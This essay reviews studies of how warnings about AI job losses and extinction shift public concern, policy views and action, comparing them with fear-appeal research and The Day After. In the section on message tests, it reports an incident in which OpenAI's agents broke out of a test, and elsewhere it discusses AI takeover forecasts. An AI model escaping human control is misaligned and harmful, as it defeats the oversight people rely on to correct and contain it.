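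In UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), AI forecasts, taken together, made people modestly more concerned about technology causing unemployment. Forecasts with nearer dates didn't generally cause more concern than the one with a distant date, and none changed people's support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

### Why would 2060 be scarier than 2026?

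According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read forecasts of AI and robots replacing workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, expected automation a little sooner than people who hadn't. But of the forecast dates, only 2060, taken by itself, significantly raised worry about losing a job.

ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the worry was about the next ten years. That is odd, because a forecast for 2060 gives people little reason to fear for their jobs before 2034, and a 45-year-old participant will be 81 in 2060. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 more believable. They may be right, but they didn't test whether believability made the difference.

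The result could also be due to chance. If the four groups were the same size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. If a date raised concern by only 3 or 4 points, the experiment could easily have missed the effect.

A forecast of job losses by 2030 would probably seem more believable today than it did to Menon and Zhang's participants. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agree with Anthropic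 CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

General unease hasn't grown in the same way. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in November 2021, and 38% in December 2022. The figure reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. Nearly all of the rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concern hasn't risen further during three more years of warnings.

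### A speech and a petition

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered experiment for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a made-up politician's speech about AI and automation, and a control group read none. Depending on the version, the speech promised growth and new jobs, warned of fewer and worse jobs, or said that either could happen. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

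In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that by 6.7 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Yet all three speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Simply thinking about AI may have had some effect, whatever the politician said.

The researchers also offered participants three petitions on Change.org. Of all participants, about 43% said they would sign one and about 3% did. The link came at the very end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest by then.

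The optimistic and balanced speeches made people about 3 points less willing to sign, while the pessimistic speech made no significant difference. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, is therefore true only of the first two speeches. The researchers couldn't match signatures on the website to the speeches, so nobody knows whether the warning changed how many people actually signed.

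A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the participants about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views. The sample was small enough that the survey could easily have missed an effect half the original size. Donald Trump had also won an election and the German government had fallen in the meantime, so people had other things to think about.

### A figure for one's own occupation

Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about workers in general, but Golin and Rauh gave American workers a figure for their own occupation. It changed workers' views more when it was much worse than they had guessed. Those who had guessed at least 50 points too low became 9 points more likely to say they would join a union, and wanted a universal basic income about twice as large. Among those whose guesses were too low by less than that, willingness to join a union rose by about 3 points.

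When Golin and Rauh raised workers' estimates of their risk from automation, the workers' plans to retrain didn't change. Among workers who received no information, those who feared automation most were much more likely to plan to retrain, but probably for some reason other than fear, such as already being in an insecure job.

Saying "I will retrain" in a survey is as easy as saying "I will join a union", so the ease of making promises can't fully explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a worker who learns her risk is 60% still doesn't know which course to take or whether it would help. The workers in Lergetporer and colleagues' study, who did change their training plans, had seen an outside estimate of what machines could do in their occupation, which may have given them a better idea of what to learn next.

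Golin and Rauh told some workers that the figure was a finding of expert economists at Oxford, and told others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs. The stated source made no clear difference.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

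In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven bands, so this was a move from one band to the next. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer after the talk and 6 gave a lower one.

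Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on extinction, and even before the talk their median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the researchers, unlike the audience, weren't asked to assume unimpeded development. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the true rise was smaller than the measured one. The speaker co-wrote the study, and nobody has checked whether the change lasted. Still, it is fair evidence that an hour of argument can persuade curious newcomers, at least for that evening.

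Arguments seem to have less effect on people who didn't seek them out. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey on the forum LessWrong in which slightly more people raised their estimates than lowered them after reading arguments about AI risk.

### Why the results differ

The table sets these experiments beside the television film *The Day After*, which researchers in the 1980s studied closely.

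| Warning | Audience | What changed | What didn't measurably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take jobs by a given year | 2,440 Americans | Slightly more concern | Support for policies |
| A politician's speech predicting fewer and worse jobs | People in three countries | 6.7 points more wanted intervention | Willingness to sign a petition |
| The automation risk others gave for one's own occupation | 4,284 American workers | More support for taxes and benefits, and for joining a union | Plans to retrain or change occupation |
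| An hour on human extinction | 89 people who chose to come | Estimated risk up 6 points | (No one measured action) |
| A film about nuclear war | Americans in 1983 | More thought and worry for some weeks | Views on policy, political action |

Much of the difference depends on how much of the warning was new to the people who heard it. The effects Golin and Rauh measured grew with the size of the surprise. The pessimistic speech made people more likely to mention job losses mainly if they had been optimistic about AI, and the Harvard talk affected newcomers most. A general warning that AI will reduce jobs won't surprise most Americans, since 70% already expect it to.

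The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a warning that changes one may not change another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI chatbots tried to change people's opinions or get them to do something, such as signing a real petition. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 points, but there was no evidence that success at changing attitudes was correlated with success at changing behaviour.

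Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech moved opinion but not willingness to sign, perhaps because the politician argued about the economy and never asked anyone to sign anything. Someone who wants signatures should probably argue for signing.

### *The Day After*

More than a dozen research teams studied the effects of *The Day After*, and Fiske reviews their work.

The film made people think about nuclear war more for several weeks, and it made them more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food and how many people would survive. People who hadn't watched it also thought about nuclear war more, so the enormous publicity probably mattered more than the film.

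Researchers questioned groups ranging from single classrooms to national samples, from minutes to months after the broadcast. They found no measurable change in opinions on arms control or defence spending, in how likely people thought a war was, or in their trust in leaders. An earlier study of the documentary *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945* had found much the same.

A large majority already wanted a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, so the film had few people left to convert. Fiske also notes that the film didn't address policy or whether political action works. She expects that thinking harder about a subject mostly pushes people further in the direction they already lean. If so, a frightening film about AI might make one viewer want to slow AI development and another want to build AI before China does.

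*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues. The studies Fiske reviewed support only the weaker claim that the film got people's attention. A film can also matter by reaching one powerful person. President Reagan saw *The Day After* and wrote in his diary that it depressed him, though that doesn't show it changed his policy.

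### Fear works better with something to do

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. Psychologists have tested hundreds, mostly about health. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers covering about 27,000 people and found that, on average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if you picked at random one person who got the frightening message and one who didn't, the first would be more persuaded about 58% of the time.

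Frightening messages worked better when they also described something effective that people could do, and when they asked for a single act instead of a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. A stricter 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only the few experiments that varied both the threat and the advice and then measured behaviour. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something about it. The two teams disagree about whether fear without advice is useless or just weaker, but campaigners should include the advice either way.

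These findings apply much better to warnings about losing one's job to automation than to warnings about an AI takeover. People frightened into retraining or having a cancer test get the whole benefit themselves, but almost none of the benefit of writing to a senator about a takeover goes to the person who writes.

A date can help here if it is a deadline for acting rather than a prediction of when the threat will arrive. Nobody can tell the translator when software will end her work, but a college can tell her that enrolment closes on 12 September, and that date will still be correct if the forecast about her job is wrong. The date of a vote on a bill gives voters a similar deadline. No experiment seems to have compared deadlines for acting with predicted dates for the threat. A good experiment would give workers a date for the threat, a figure for their own occupation, a deadline for a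 particular course, or some combination of these, and count how many had enrolled three months later.

### Jobs, children and an escaped AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. On average, messages about jobs did best, those about children came second, and those about existential risk came last.

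The researchers partly explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. These reasons are plausible, but the test can't separate their effects. It also can't show that any of the messages would make people act, since forcing people to choose between messages always produces a winner. In the focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own job to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

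Extinction may also have done badly because people found it implausible. That can change, as the research firm Engagious found when it tested messages on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. In the first round, its script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the script instead described the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out that summer. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like scaremongering.

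This was a small study of discussion groups, and the firm rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole change. But the result fits the flood insurance research, in which people responded more to a recent event than to decades of records. The change may also have been sensible, because a model that has actually broken out of a test is evidence of its power, whereas a company head who warns about his own product might be exaggerating.

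People in the first round supported six specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to shut systems down in a crisis. This may be the most useful finding for campaigners because, if it is true more widely, they don't need to frighten anyone to win support for such rules.

However, none of these studies found a way to get people who agree with a warning about AI to treat the issue as a priority. The closest evidence comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who used online search records, although searching for a topic is weak evidence that it would affect someone's vote. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of famous open letters and summits, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with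 a chatbot.

### What a missed date would cost

Nobody seems to have studied how much trust people lose in a forecaster when a catastrophe he predicted doesn't happen on time. Probability gives some idea of how much they should lose. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or to have no idea, and that without a reliable warning the chance of a catastrophe in 2027 is 1%. The table shows how much she should still trust him if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. It assumes that a reliable forecaster's percentages are accurate, and that he is right 90% of the time when he says flatly that something will happen.

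| What he said about 2027 | Chance he is reliable, after a quiet 2027 |
|---|---|
| "It will happen" | 9% |
| "A 50% chance" | 34% |
| "A 30% chance" | 41% |
| "A 10% chance" | 48% |

A forecaster who flatly predicts an AI takeover loses nearly all his credibility if none happens, but he loses almost none if he gave it a 10% chance. Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year at nearer 10% than 1%, so if 2027 passes without one, that should hardly count against him. But many listeners will remember that he warned of a takeover, forget the percentage, and judge him as if he had made the flat prediction. They may then trust the next warning less, even if it comes from someone else.

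Putting a date in a title is especially risky. *AI 2027* is a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress by Kokotajlo and his co-authors. The figure he gave in his debate with Erdil implies up to a 79% chance that 2027 will pass without the speed-up he expects. Menon and Zhang's 2026 forecast also has little time left to come true. AI has improved faster than most people predicted, but only about 3% of American workers say they have lost a job to it since 2023, so the participants who doubted that date had a point.

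Giving no date also has a drawback. A warning that could come true at any time can never be proved wrong, so a sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should believe it. Forecasters can earn trust by also making dated predictions that can soon be checked, such as what AI systems will be able to do by next summer, and by publishing the ones they get wrong.

### Is public calm a fair judgement?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who predict a transformed society have a heavy burden of proof. They say that experts' disagreement about this is mostly about how technology develops over long periods, and that computer scientists have no special authority on that. Confident forecasts of this kind date back at least to the 1900s, when the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity"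 by 2025. Even Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent people to warn about AI, has attributed his concern partly to being "mildly depressed".

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many thought other problems were more urgent or said AI was not yet a threat, and 23% rejected the idea that it would cause extinction. It is reasonable for people not to fully believe any of the experts when they hear them contradict each other and know that some of them sell AI.

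This is a good defence against anyone who says that a catastrophe is certain, or certain by some year, but a much weaker one against someone who says there is a 5% chance. People insure their houses without proof that they will burn down, and a 5% chance of extinction is high. Fisher and Severini also wrote in January 2025, before much of the progress that most forecasters underestimated. A sceptic can still say that the true chance is far below 5%, but that is also a forecast and needs its own evidence.

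### Is it right to frighten people?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction from AI, though he deeply disagrees with them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he objects to organisations that use polls to find which fears will turn the public against AI, and then spread those fears. He compares this with nuclear power. He thinks exaggerated fear held it back, and that millions of people died early from air pollution caused by the fuels used instead.

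Ng has a stake in faster AI development, but his comparison is fair, since false alarms can also kill people. His complaint about choosing messages is harder to assess. A campaigner with five true concerns who leads with the one voters care about is doing ordinary politics, and Ng's allies do it too. This becomes dishonest if she doesn't hold that concern, or if she leaves people with less accurate beliefs.

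Trippenbach and colleagues come close to that line. They recommend vivid stories of present harm, such as suicides, because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They acknowledge that such stories can make the harm seem more common than it is, but consider the stories useful regardless of how common the harm is. The tactic may also fail to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Parents alarmed by chatbots will ask for protections for children, and a law that provides them needn't address that risk.

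Some campaigners do put the extinction message first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a gathering in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology learned how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity. They are entitled to say so if they believe it, but their followers came for other topics and, unlike the Harvard audience, didn't choose to hear this message.

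A frightening message can leave people worse off if they can't do anything about the threat. The kind of hopelessness that followed *The Day After* can discourage the action campaigners want. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, worse news about automation made workers somewhat more likely to say they wouldn't vote. People can also reasonably prefer not to know things they can't use, as James Watson did when he declined to learn about one of his genes.

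A person's interest in being left in peace is weaker when their choices affect others. Voters who never hear about a danger can't support measures against it, and officials are less likely to fund something no voter mentions. So the case for warning the public is stronger when people have a decision to make, such as on a bill or in an election, than when there is only bad news. The case is strongest for warning the officials and company staff who can do the most and whose neglect would harm everyone else. Few of them could claim a right to be left in peace.
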